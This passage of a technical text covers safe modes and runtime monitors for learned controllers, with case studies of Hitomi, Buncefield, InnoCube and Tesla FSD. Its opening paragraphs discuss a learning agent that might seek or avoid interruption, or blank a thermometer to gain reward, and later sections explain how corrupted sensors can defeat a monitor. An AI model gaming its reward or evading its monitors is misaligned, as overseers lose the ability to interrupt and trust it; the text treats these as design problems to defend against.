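*Enter the Matrix* (2017) discusses other ways to hide from the agent any loss of reward caused by an interruption. Engineers can switch learning off when the interruption starts, or stop later rewards from changing the estimates for earlier actions. The paper itself proposes moving the agent into a simulation, where the learned policy would control a simulated tank and keep earning reward while the fallback controller ran the real one. This requires a good simulator, because an agent that scored better in the simulation than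 on the real tank would again have a reason to seek safe mode.

Making an agent indifferent to safe mode is not quite enough when it can damage its own sensors, because it then has no reason to avoid the overheating or rapid switching that triggers safe mode. Designers can penalise those causes directly and leave safe mode neutral. In the tank, a penalty of 1 point for each step with rapid switching would outweigh the 0.4 points that a blanked thermometer can add to the reward for normal control. The software can calculate this penalty from the commands it sends to the heater, without relying on thermometer A.

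## Choosing a safe mode and the conditions for entering it

A safe mode keeps a machine intact, with reduced functions, until someone finds the fault. Designers must decide what the machine does in safe mode, what triggers the mode and who ends it. Space agencies have worked out these questions in detail because they can't send anyone to repair a probe near Saturn.

### How spacecraft enter safe mode

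In safe mode, a typical spacecraft stops working through its stored commands and switches off its instruments and other non-essential equipment to save power. It turns to an orientation that keeps its temperature safe and, if it is solar-powered, points its panels at the Sun. It then waits for instructions, usually through a wide-beam antenna that doesn't need accurate pointing. Morgan describes this in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* as a general-purpose response that gives engineers on Earth time to diagnose complicated faults.

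If the aims conflict, JPL's 1995 guide gives priority to protecting the hardware, then receiving commands, then sending data. In the long run, engineers can't repair the craft unless it can receive commands. The US Air Force Safety Center's *Self aid in space* therefore advises that a satellite should never turn off its command receivers.

A safe mode also has to last, and JPL typically asks for two weeks. JPL has the spacecraft's own software handle a fault only if the ground team can't, or if the fault needs a response within two weeks.

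Most triggers combine a limit on some measurement with a persistence filter. Morgan explains that this filter screens out brief disturbances and can also delay a general response so that a more specific one acts first. For example, a monitor on the heated tank might wait 60 seconds before turning off the heater, to give the software time to stop using a bad thermometer.

A good trigger can work with little information about the fault. One on Cassini, the Saturn orbiter, responded to low voltage. If one of the three generators short-circuited, the power system disconnected all three, switched off non-essential equipment and restarted the main computer. The software then reconnected the working generators and put the spacecraft into safe mode.

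The other trigger was a timer that restarted whenever a command arrived from Earth. If none came for several days, Cassini entered safe mode and waited 15 hours for a command. It then swapped parts of its radio system, waiting five to seven hours between swaps, until a command got through. The timer could respond to any fault that stopped commands from arriving, including faults that nobody had listed.

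Responses should start mild and become more severe. JPL also requires that entering safe mode by mistake must not endanger the spacecraft. Most responses disable themselves after their last step, so a false alarm can't make them repeat forever. The command timer's response keeps repeating, because stopping it wouldn't help a spacecraft that can't receive commands.

People usually decide when a spacecraft leaves safe mode. If a fault response cancels an ordinary list of commands, the software does not restart that list. The Air Force Safety Center advises that a satellite in safe mode do nothing and await orders, but it calls this advice controversial because many modern satellites can diagnose and fix minor problems themselves.

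Safe modes are common. Pujari, Imken and Lightsey (2019), in *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, used records of 240 entries by 21 spacecraft. They fitted a Weibull distribution, a standard choice for failure times, to the gaps between entries and another to the recovery times. In the first, the chance that the next entry comes within t days is

1 − e^(−(t/228)^0.867)

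On this curve, 80% of the gaps between safe-mode entries last no more than 400 days, and the average gap is about 245 days. On the other curve, 71.5% of recoveries finish within 72 hours and the average recovery takes 56 hours, so these spacecraft spent about 1% of their time recovering. In a more detailed fit, about one recovery in 20 belongs to a separate group that took around nine days, still within JPL's two weeks. The analysis leaves out cascades, in which one entry leads to another, so it may understate how often safe modes occur.

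### Stopping, degrading or continuing

A chemical plant's equivalent is a trip, an automatic shutdown that closes a valve or cuts the power to a heater. A trip can be simpler than a spacecraft's safe mode because the plant may need no further control once the valve has closed. A spacecraft has to keep measuring and correcting its orientation, so its safe mode depends on working sensors in a way that a trip often doesn't.

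The tank has a choice of responses when thermometer A fails:

| Response | Water in a 20 °C room | Water in a 10 °C room | Needs a working thermometer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop: heater off | cools to 20 °C | cools to 10 °C | no |
| Degrade: constant 300 watts | 80 °C | 70 °C | no |
| Continue: plain policy on B and C | 80 °C | 78 °C | yes |

Turning the heater off rules out boiling, but the water becomes 5 °C too cold within about 12 minutes. A constant 300 watts is a better first response to the loss of all three thermometers, since it can't boil the water unless the room reaches 40 °C. This setting doesn't help if the heater is stuck at full power. Continuing with thermometers B and C gives the best control, but it depends on the software having correctly identified A as the faulty one.

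Some machines can't reach a safe state immediately. A lander can't pause halfway down, and cutting power to the two-legged robot Cassie can topple it. For these machines, safe mode has to finish or abandon the task in a controlled way. A walking robot might lower itself to the ground, which takes a second or two and still requires readings from its legs.

During a critical event, such as entering orbit around a planet, JPL ranks completing the event above the safety of the spacecraft. The rule that a false alarm must be harmless also becomes only a goal. A spacecraft that misses its one chance to enter orbit may stay healthy and still fail its mission. Priorities therefore have to change with the phase of the task, and designers need to decide in advance when each phase begins and ends.

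An agent shouldn't always stop just because it can. A car can brake for any unexplained obstacle, but needless braking is a nuisance and can cause accidents. Designers can reduce these problems by matching the response to the danger, as a recent driving system does.

### The Simplex architecture

Simplex is a standard way to combine a learned controller with a safe mode. It adds a simple fallback controller and a monitor that switches between the two. Engineers have to show that the fallback controller works and that the monitor switches to it while it can still recover the system, but they don't have to prove that the learned controller is safe.

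Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a version for a pendulum that balances upright on a rotating arm. If the motor stops, the pendulum falls, so the fallback is a conventional balancing controller. They first estimated the region of states from which this controller can recover. The monitor calculates

v = xᵀPx

where x lists the angles and speeds of the pendulum and arm, measured from the balanced position, and P is a matrix that describes the shape of the region. At v = 0 the pendulum is balanced and still. Anywhere below v = 1, the fallback controller should be able to recover.

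The monitor recalculates v every two milliseconds and switches to the fallback controller when v reaches 1. It returns control to the neural network only when v is below 0.1. Without this gap, the two controllers could alternate rapidly near the limit. In one demonstration, the pendulum began to fall after a push while the neural network was in control. The fallback controller steadied it, and the network then resumed control.

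The monitor also checks that the network's commands arrive on time, which matters because the slowest measured control cycle took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available.

Checking only the current state can still miss the danger, because one bad command might carry the pendulum out of the recoverable region before the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a full guarantee requires predicting the next state. They left the prediction out because their estimate of the region was conservative and the problem never occurred in their experiments.

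In *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), the learned controller drives a simulated car. A separate detector uses a geometric method to find obstacles from lidar data. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle is at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the lidar and the software. This guarantee determines the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time.

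An earlier design braked for any obstacle that the learned software had missed. The new one uses the learned software's estimate of lane positions. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores those further away. A planner that accepts restrictions can also propose a new path before the safety software overrides it.

Using a learned output inside the safety software is risky, so Bansal and colleagues worked out when it is acceptable. Suppose a fault in an early processing step reaches the learned obstacle detector, and the safety software also uses that step's output. If an error in the learned detector leads to a bad driving decision with probability f₁, and the fault spreads to the safety software with probability f₃, both protections fail with probability f₁ × f₃. If f₁ and f₃ are both 0.5, that is 25%, compared with zero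 if the safety software doesn't use that step. Lane detection is acceptable because it neither feeds into obstacle detection nor depends on it.

The proof assumes that every sensor works, but the lidar supplies both the learned software and the safety software. The proof rules out this kind of shared input for processing steps.

*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos, 2026) says that the value of such a wrapper depends on which faults the monitor covers, how fast it switches, what the fallback controller can do, and how independent the parts are. Adding a monitor without checking these factors gives little assurance.

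### When the monitor depends on the faulty sensor

In the pendulum experiment, the neural network, the fallback controller and the monitor all used the same two angle sensors, so a biased sensor could cause errors in all three. A better algorithm can't always fix this, as the tank example shows.

Suppose a monitor should turn off the heater when the water passes 95 °C, and it knows only thermometer A's readings and the heater power. Compare two situations:

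| | Thermometer A | Room | Heater power | Reading | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 4 °C | 380 watts | 80 °C | 80 °C |
| 2 | reads 16 °C low | 20 °C | 380 watts | 80 °C | 96 °C |

A monitor that relies on a single thermometer cannot distinguish a constant bias from a real difference in room temperature, yet it should switch to the safe mode only when the thermometer is biased. Any rule will therefore either switch needlessly when the thermometer is accurate or fail to switch when it is biased.

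*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) turns this argument into a general condition. Suppose up to q measurement channels can report arbitrary values, and the monitor must not interrupt the learned controller while the system is inside its normal region. The monitor can then guarantee safety only if the remaining channels still determine the safety-relevant quantity after any 2q channels are removed. This condition is also sufficient when measurements have no random error and switching is instant. The claim that it is necessary assumes that the learned controller can drive the system into the state that the sensors fail to reveal.

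For thermometers in the same water, the condition gives the familiar answer that tolerating one faulty thermometer takes three.

The theorem concerns deliberate attacks, but its guarantee covers any false readings, so it also protects against broken hardware. The impossibility half is more pessimistic for accidents, because a broken sensor seldom produces exactly the false readings needed to mislead a monitor. However, the tank table shows that a constant bias can mislead one without an attacker.

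There are two ways to make the condition easier to meet. One is to have the monitor determine only the quantity that matters for safety, which may take fewer sensors than determining the complete state. In a simulated mobile network with six cells, a monitor that had to determine the load on every cell could tolerate one corrupted channel, but one that needed only the total load could tolerate three. The other way is to add sensors that the expected faults can't affect. In the same network, three trusted counters were enough to determine the state by themselves, so all six other channels could be wrong at once.

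A monitor that doesn't meet the condition can still be safe if it may interrupt normal operation. It switches to the safe mode if any state that fits the readings is dangerous. For example, if engineers know that thermometer A is never more than 4 °C off, switching at a reading of 91 °C ensures that the water can't pass 95 °C unnoticed, apart from random error. The monitor will also switch needlessly when the thermometer is correct and reads between 91 and 95 °C.

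In Al-Eryani's simulation, the safe limit was a load of 1. A monitor that considered every possible state kept the load below 0.6. Another monitor, which relied on a single estimate that was wrong, never switched to the safe mode, and the load reached 52.9.

### Hitomi

The Japanese X-ray satellite Hitomi broke up on 26 March 2016, less than six weeks after launch. Its monitor had relied on the same false estimate as its controller, and its safe mode didn't work. The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), by Japan's space agency, JAXA, reconstructs the events from the satellite's data and from simulations. Times are in Japan Standard Time.

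Hitomi measured its rotation with gyroscopes. A Kalman filter estimated their bias by comparing their readings with those from a star tracker, a camera that works out orientation from the stars. After each turn to a new target, the software reset the filter and made it respond strongly to new readings, so that observations could start sooner. The bias estimate briefly became too high, and further star tracker readings normally brought it down.

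At about 4:10 that morning, after a planned turn, the star tracker began supplying readings, then stopped. It had probably found too few bright stars, and engineers had not yet adjusted its settings in orbit. The bias estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees an hour, so the software calculated that the satellite was rotating when it wasn't. JAXA considers a gyroscope fault very unlikely.

The star tracker was working again by about 4:14. But in four minutes, an error of 21.7 degrees an hour grows to 1.4 degrees, and the software rejected any star-tracker reading that differed from its own estimate by more than 1 degree. It therefore rejected the correct readings from then on. Seven years later, Hakuto-R's software rejected correct altimeter readings for the same reason.

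Hitomi changed the speed of its reaction wheels, which turn the satellite by spinning faster or slower, to stop the rotation that didn't exist. This made it actually rotate. By the last radio contact, shortly after 10:00, the side that should have faced the Sun pointed about 123 degrees away from it.

Hitomi carried a Sun sensor that could have revealed the error in its estimated orientation, but the designers didn't use it to trigger safe mode. The sensor measured the Sun's angle accurately only up to 20 degrees, while the angle could reach 30 degrees during normal observations, and needless safe modes would have reduced observing time. The monitor instead calculated the Sun's direction from the software's false orientation, so it didn't detect the error. The designers also considered an alarm for when a star tracker's readings were no longer being used. They left that check to operators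 on the ground, but didn't explain the procedure to them well enough.

Safe mode eventually started for a different reason, excess momentum in the wheels. Magnetic coils normally slow the wheels to reduce their momentum, but the coils couldn't do this properly because the satellite's estimate of its orientation was false. At the last contact the momentum was 112 newton-metre-seconds, just below the limit of 120. JAXA estimates that it passed the limit between 10:06 and 10:10, and the satellite switched to a safe mode that used thrusters. A working Sun-angle check could have started a milder safe mode that used the wheels earlier, and cleared the false bias estimate.

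The thrusters had the wrong settings. Operators had uploaded new ones on 28 February, after Hitomi extended a long boom that changed its balance. Preparing the settings involved copying numbers from one program to another and making the negative ones positive. The person responsible had never done this before, had no manual and left the minus signs in. Another operator was supposed to run a simulation but never received clear instructions, and JAXA did not check that the simulation had been run.

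As a result, commands to slow the rotation sped it up. At 21.7 degrees an hour, Hitomi had taken almost 17 hours to turn once, which put no strain on its structure. JAXA estimates that the solar panels would break off at about 150 degrees a second, some 25,000 times faster. They probably broke off at around 10:37, about half an hour after safe mode began.

A check that used the Sun sensor directly or a time limit on rejecting the star tracker could have saved Hitomi, but better gyroscopes would not have. Running the safe mode in a simulator with its new settings would have revealed the thruster error four weeks before the satellite needed that mode.

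### Buncefield

The Buncefield oil depot in England had an independent safety instrument, but it was not working when the ordinary level gauge failed. On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began to fill Tank 912 with petrol, at 550 cubic metres an hour according to Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006). The gauge reading stopped changing at about 3:00 the next morning, although petrol was still flowing in. The tank should have been full by 5:20.

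A separate switch near the top of the tank should have prevented an overflow. According to IFSEC Global's *Poor maintenance and safety management caused Buncefield fire, report finds*, it was set higher than the ordinary alarms and should have sounded its own alarm and closed the pipeline valves, but it did neither. Petrol spilled from vents in the roof and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded. CMS's *Buncefield Investigation Board publishes Final Report* reports that 43 people were injured.

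The switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in its working position. OHS Online's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011) reports that the supplier hadn't told its customers this. The switch was separate from the gauge, as it should have been, but that didn't help while the switch was inoperative.

The gauge's failure was also predictable, because it had stuck repeatedly since maintenance in August 2005. Elliott (2016), in *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident*, counts 14 faults in tank gauging in three months. TWinFM, a trade news service, reports that neither the site's managers nor its maintenance contractors responded effectively. Each time the gauge stuck, the tank depended on the switch, but the fault was easy to treat as a nuisance when the gauge recovered without an accident.

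Comparing the gauge reading with the pipeline flow would have quickly exposed the stuck gauge. Between 3:00 and 5:20, the pipeline delivered nearly 1,300 cubic metres of petrol while the reading stayed the same. The gauging system could also raise an alarm if a tank's level didn't move as the operator intended. According to the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, it appears that nobody had set this function up correctly for Tank 912, and that operators weren't using it properly.

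Testing is important because a safety switch can fail without any visible effect until someone needs it. Suppose the heated tank has a separate switch that fails silently once every 20 years on average. If it is tested every year, a failure goes unnoticed for about six months on average, so the switch is broken about 2.5% of the time. If nobody tests it, the chance that it is broken after ten years is 1 − e^(−10/20), or 39%. If thermometer faults would otherwise overheat the tank once every ten years, the water would boil about once every 400 years with the tested switch, compared with about once every 25 years with a switch that has a 39% chance of being broken.

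These figures assume that the thermometer and the switch fail independently. They also assume that the test covers the whole path from sensor to heater and leaves the switch ready for use, because a test that leaves the lever in the wrong position does more harm than no test.

The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007) first recommends a systematic assessment of how reliable each site's protection needs to be, then high-integrity systems to keep fuel in the tanks. The corresponding precaution for a learned agent is a safety instrument that shares no sensors or software with the policy.

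### False alarms and late entry

Hitomi's designers had a reason to avoid needless safe modes, because each one stops scientific work. One way to weigh this is to compare the costs. Let c be the cost of entering safe mode needlessly, L the loss from staying out when the fault is real, and p the probability that it is real. Entering is worthwhile when

p × L > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (c + L)

Hitomi's planned life was three years, or about 26,000 hours. If a needless safe mode had taken up 56 hours, the average recovery time for interplanetary spacecraft, entering safe mode would have been worthwhile whenever the chance of otherwise losing the satellite was above about 0.2%. Hitomi orbited the Earth, so recovery might have been quicker and the threshold lower.

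The calculation assumes that safe mode works and that entering it is not itself dangerous. Because Hitomi's thruster settings were faulty, a necessary entry into safe mode destroyed the satellite, and a needless one could have done the same. The first step is therefore to make safe mode harmless, because designers can then use more sensitive triggers.

Whether a detector with frequent false alarms is usable in the tank depends on the response it triggers. The one-sided cumulative sum test described earlier raises a false alarm every 31 hours, or about 280 times a year. If each alarm turned the heater off for two hours, the water would repeatedly fall to about 45 °C, which would make the detector unusable. If each alarm instead set the heater to 300 watts for two hours, the water would stay at 80 °C in a 20 °C room, and the detector would be acceptable. A sensitive detector can therefore start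 a mild response, but cutting the power should require stronger evidence or a separate instrument.

An agent can wait for stronger evidence only if it can still detect and confirm the fault, switch modes and recover before damage occurs. The physics of the system determines how much time it has. With the heater stuck at full power, water at 80 °C boils in about 21 minutes. A one-minute persistence filter lets the water warm by only about 1 °C, whereas Mars Polar Lander had only milliseconds to spare.

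The monitor should also trigger the fallback controller before the state becomes dangerous, because by then the controller may be unable to recover. According to Al-Eryani, people often confuse the safe region with the recoverable region. For example, a car heading for a wall at motorway speed is still undamaged one metre away, but no braking controller can stop it in time.

Leaving safe mode too soon is also risky. Nesti and colleagues' monitor returns control automatically, which suits a pendulum that someone has pushed, because the disturbance is over. A loose cable may work for a minute and then fail again, so a normal reading doesn't show that the fault has gone. Automatic return is reasonable after a disturbance with a known cause, but after an unexplained sensor fault a person should inspect the equipment first, as on a spacecraft. If the policy has a memory, operators should also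 clear it before returning control, or the policy may act on false readings from before the switch to safe mode.

### A checklist for the heated tank

These rules put the tank's responses in order of severity:

| Trigger | Response | Return to normal |
|---|---|---|
| One thermometer differs from the other two by more than 2 °C for a minute | plain policy uses the other two; operator receives a report | after repair and calibration |
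| No two thermometers agree, or their readings don't respond to the heater | constant 300 watts; learning stops | operator decides |
| Separate switch detects water above 95 °C | switch cuts the heater's power | manual reset after inspection |

The figures suit this tank and would be different for another one. Before putting the agent in charge, its designers should go through the following points:

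1. **Check that each response is harmless.** Trigger each one with nothing wrong, in both a warm and a cold room. For a use where cold water does damage, turning the heater off needs a backup heater.
2. **Keep the last protection separate.** Give the 95 °C switch its own sensor and power supply, preferably of a different type from the thermometers, and wire it directly to the heater's supply. The agent should have no command that can disable it.
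3. **Confirm that it is fast enough.** At full power, water at 95 °C takes nearly six minutes to boil. The switch has to act well within that time, even with its slowest sensor response.
4. **Test the switch from end to end every year.** Warm its sensor past 95 °C and check that the heater current stops. Afterwards, have a second person confirm that the switch is back in its working position.
5. **Make common-cause faults part of the test.** In a simulator, freeze all three thermometers at 76 °C. The plain policy then heats the water towards 96 °C, and the second rule should respond long before the separate switch does.
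6. **Limit how long the software can reject a reading.** After ten minutes of steady disagreement, it should alert the operator and reconsider which source is wrong, instead of trusting its own estimate indefinitely.
7. **Respond to silence.** If the agent's software sends no valid command for ten seconds, a separate timer should set the heater to 300 watts.
8. **Retest safe mode after every change.** This includes new settings, a replacement heater and a retrained policy. Run the exact files that the tank will use, and don't install them until someone has checked the result.
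9. **Keep the evidence.** Record the readings, the heater power and the trigger before, during and after each entry, in storage that a restart doesn't erase.
10. **Count every entry and every fault that clears by itself.** Set a number in advance, such as three in a month, at which the agent stays switched off until someone has found the cause.

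## Assessing learned controllers already in service

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations and laboratory robots, but a few learned controllers already point satellites or drive cars. When judging any of them, it helps to ask which sensors it depends on, how it detects faults, what takes over when it can't continue, whether it still learns from live measurements, and what happened when something went wrong.

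### Spacecraft: many papers, two flight demonstrations

*Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 203 papers on tasks ranging from pointing a satellite to planning its observations. It assigns each paper to the first category that applies in an ordered list.

| Main form of testing | Papers |
|---|---|
| In orbit | 3 |
| Physical testbed | 4 |
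| Real hardware in a loop with a simulation | 5 |
| Flight processor or flight software | 2 |
| Simulation with random or unfamiliar conditions | 52 |
| High-fidelity simulation | 6 |
| Simplified or unspecified simulation, and other cases | 131 |

The last three rows contain 93% of the papers. The three papers on orbital tests describe only two demonstrations, because two of the papers report the same demonstration.

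That demonstration used Astrobee, a free-flying robot inside the International Space Station. On the robot's first attempt to return to its dock, a safe recovery mode took over. The second attempt succeeded, but an operator had to start it. The learned controller backed the robot away from the dock by less than the half metre ordered, but within the limits for success. Without these details, readers could take "succeeded in orbit" to mean that the robot managed alone.

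A project described as "flown in space" may not have run its learned controller there. One project on the European Space Agency's OPS-SAT satellite tested the software meant to run a learned controller but never ran the learned part in orbit, so Lu and colleagues count it under flight software.

The review also has little to report on broken sensors, at least in attitude control, which means keeping a spacecraft pointed the right way. Nearly all the fault studies it describes there concern actuators. They typically assume that

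applied torque = (1 − e) × commanded torque + a

where e is the fraction of its strength that an actuator has lost and a is a constant error. Several methods estimate e and a, then pass them to the policy. A gyroscope that reads 30% low could mislead such a method into concluding that a healthy wheel has lost 30% of its torque.

In one experiment with real reaction wheels, the ranking of the learned and conventional controllers changed with the sensor noise and with physical effects missing from their models. This is a reason to test each controller on its own hardware, but it is little evidence of how the controllers would perform with stuck or biased sensors.

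### The InnoCube satellite

The other flight demonstration took place on InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite built by the University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Berlin. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports that a neural network first took control of the satellite's orientation on 30 October 2025.

Once a second, the network received the satellite's estimated orientation, its rotation rate, the speeds of its three reaction wheels and the magnetic field. It also received the previous second's values and its own last command. It then chose a torque for each wheel. The team trained the network entirely in simulation, so a faulty sensor in orbit could cause a bad command but couldn't change what the network had learned.

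The simulation included sensor errors based on tests of the satellite's hardware in a vacuum chamber. Each training run had its own constant gyroscope bias, plus new random noise at every step. This is closer to a real gyroscope than noise alone, but the network still has no way to measure the bias.

In the main tests, a manoeuvre counted as successful if the error stayed below 1 degree on every axis for at least 15 seconds.

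| Test | Learned controller | Conventional controller |
|---|---|---|
| Same turn repeated | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Different turns | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

The comparison overstates the learned controller's advantage. InnoCube's original mission needed an accuracy of only 17 degrees for its most demanding task, so nobody had tuned the conventional controller to reach 1 degree. The conventional controller would have passed all seven repeated turns if the limit had been 1.8 degrees. Djebko and colleagues present it as a reference rather than a direct competitor.

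Even with 13 successes out of 13, the failure rate could be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. The satellite also took longer to settle than the simulation predicted, averaging 66 seconds instead of 34 on the repeated turns.

#### Trouble with the wheels

Some of that delay came from faults that the simulation had left out. Each wheel could fail to respond to commands for up to about 20 seconds after it was switched on. At low speeds the wheels sometimes stopped responding, and the measured speed could jump by more than 150 revolutions per minute (rpm) when the real speed had not jumped.

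During one manoeuvre on 8 December 2025, one wheel twice stopped responding to the network's commands for several seconds and then jumped in speed. The satellite took 132 seconds to settle, but the network kept overall control and reached its target once the wheel responded again.

That is good evidence that the network can recover from brief actuator trouble. The evidence on false readings is weaker. The clearest example, a false jump of about 185 rpm, occurred during a wheel test, not one of the reported pointing manoeuvres. The team knew the reading was wrong because the satellite's orientation didn't change.

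#### The gyroscope as both sensor and judge

InnoCube's dependence on its gyroscope is more serious. The satellite has no star tracker, and the experiments didn't use its Sun sensors. The software calculated the orientation by adding up the gyroscope's rotation rates, and the team used the same calculation to judge the results.

If the gyroscope has a leftover bias of 0.01 degrees a second, the network will bring the *measured* rotation to zero and leave the satellite turning slowly the other way. After two minutes the satellite will be 1.2 degrees off target, while the data still show a perfect result. Djebko and colleagues acknowledge that the true accuracy is hard to determine without an external reference.

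Before calibration, the bias on one axis was 0.76 degrees a second, more than 100 times the false rotation that led to the loss of Hitomi. The team corrected for it, but with a correction this large, much depends on the calibration staying valid.

#### What takes over

A monitor called the Safety Cage runs alongside the network and switches the controller off if the satellite turns faster than 20 degrees a second or exceeds another limit, such as the maximum wheel speed. No fallback controller then takes over, as one would in the Simplex designs described earlier. The wheels receive no commands, and after a while the software turns them off. Operators have to reset the system before another experiment.

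Doing nothing is a reasonable safe mode for this satellite. It has solar panels on all its long sides, so it collects enough power even while tumbling. A spacecraft that must keep its panels pointed at the Sun couldn't use this safe mode.

The Safety Cage never intervened during the experiments, so its record in orbit shows only that it raised no false alarms. Its rotation limit also relies on the same gyroscope as the network. The satellite carries a spare control board with its own gyroscope, but the board normally stays off. For safety reasons, the team dropped a plan to run both boards at once.

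The limit on wheel speed provides some protection that doesn't depend on the gyroscope. Suppose the gyroscope sticks at a false rotation rate, and the network keeps speeding up the wheels to cancel it. The software allows at most 1,500 rpm on two wheels and 700 rpm on the third. Starting from rest, the fastest rotation that a wheel can cause is

wheel's moment of inertia × wheel speed / satellite's moment of inertia

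With the published values, this gives about 12 degrees a second around two axes and 24 around the third. The satellite would tumble, and its rotation around the third axis could slightly exceed the limit of 20 degrees a second without the monitor detecting it. The limit is partly meant to protect the satellite's flexible antennas. The tumbling would be a nuisance and might strain the antennas, but it would be far less severe than the spin that broke up Hitomi.

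The wheel-speed limit could switch off a healthy controller, because the speed readings sometimes jump. With the third wheel at 550 rpm, a false jump of 185 rpm would read as 735 rpm, enough to trigger the limit. Djebko and colleagues don't describe a persistence check that would prevent this. On InnoCube, a false alarm only cuts short a 15-minute experiment.

### Tesla's driving software in poor visibility

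Far more people depend on Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating how the software behaves when its cameras can't see well.

NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes. On 18 March 2026 it moved to a more detailed engineering analysis (EA26002). According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

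Tesla's FSD relies only on cameras. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and introduced software meant to detect when the camera view has become too poor, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system. If it works, it warns the driver, who then takes over.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD system didn't detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

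#### How early a warning has to come

A late warning can be almost as bad as none, because the fallback is a person who may not be ready. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres a second, about 67 miles an hour, towards a stationary vehicle. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The car needs

30 × 1.5 + 30² / (2 × 7) ≈ 109 metres

to stop, so the warning has to come at least 3.6 seconds before impact. If the driver takes three seconds to react, it has to come 5.1 seconds before. These figures are illustrative, as NHTSA's summaries don't give the speeds or warning times in the nine crashes.

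Stopping automatically might not solve the problem. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports, so the public can't tell whether a sensor problem contributed. These crashes are separate from the nine in EA26002.

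#### Tesla's position

Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Tesla also said in April 2025 that it had developed "direct photon-counting" and that this eliminates the loss of performance caused by glare. Even if that is correct, it may not help with fog or dust. Better processing might recover some of the picture when glare overwhelms a camera with light, but thick dust stops light from the vehicle ahead from reaching the camera.

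Tesla says on its website that FSD requires active supervision and doesn't make the car autonomous, but other statements give a different impression. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to the company dated 2 July, NHTSA quotes a Tesla post that says FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and asks whether such claims are accurate. Their accuracy matters for safety because FSD relies on the driver as its fallback, and drivers who believe the post have less reason to watch the road in fog.

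#### What the regulator wants to know

The July letter is a useful model for questioning any operator of a learned system. It asks for the alarm threshold and training data size of two versions of the detection software, and how often each was right, missed poor visibility or raised a false alarm. It also asks how long the software takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to warn the driver.

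NHTSA also wants details of every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they cause, including any increase in missed detections. It asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. These changes make false alerts less annoying, but drivers may also be slower to notice real ones.

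In the letter, NHTSA requests everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA says the document appears particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system, but the letter doesn't describe the document's contents. The title alone is poor evidence that radar would have prevented these crashes.

Tesla had to reply to NHTSA's letter by 12 August 2026, unless the agency granted an extension. In the letter, NHTSA still calls the problem an "alleged defect", so this isn't a finding that the cars are defective. NHTSA also asks whether Tesla intends to recall any cars in connection with its changes.

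#### Why nine crashes don't give a failure rate

Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles are weak evidence of how often the detection system fails, because a missed warning causes a crash only if something is in the way and the driver doesn't react. Nine crashes could result from 900 missed warnings if one in 100 ends in a crash, or from 90,000 if one in 10,000 does.

The count may also be too low. NHTSA reports that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for crashes with FSD engaged, and believes this could have led to under-reporting. But the list also overrepresents failures, because it leaves out drives in which a timely warning prevented a crash. Estimating the failure rate would require a sample drawn from all drives in poor visibility, with or without a crash.

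#### Glare and dust are not broken cameras

EA26002 concerns working cameras in reduced visibility. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car can't clear by itself, such as airborne dust or a strong light source, and notes that wipers and headlights can deal with some rain and darkness. The closest case in earlier sections is Schiaparelli, whose rotation sensor was intact but beyond its measurement range.

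Broken cameras and fog call for different designs. A broken camera usually affects one view until someone repairs it, so the other cameras may cover for it. Fog affects every camera at once until it clears. A sensor that works differently, such as radar, might help, though it would bring its own errors.

The crashes are still relevant to hardware faults because in both cases the software has to recognise that an image no longer contains the information it needs. A system that misses glare might still detect a black image, but a camera frozen on a clear view of an empty road could be harder to detect than either.

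### Comparing the two systems

| | InnoCube | Tesla FSD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | gyroscope, magnetometer, wheel speeds | cameras |
| Fault detection | limits on rotation, wheel speeds and other values | software that looks for a degraded camera view |
| What takes over | nothing; wheels receive no commands | the driver |
| Learning in service | none; trained on the ground | software updates; NHTSA doesn't describe learning in the car |
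| Record under faults | recovered from unresponsive wheels | late or missing warnings in the crashes reviewed |
| Missing from these accounts | behaviour with a faulty gyroscope; a real intervention by the monitor | rates of missed and false alarms; behaviour with a frozen or failed camera |

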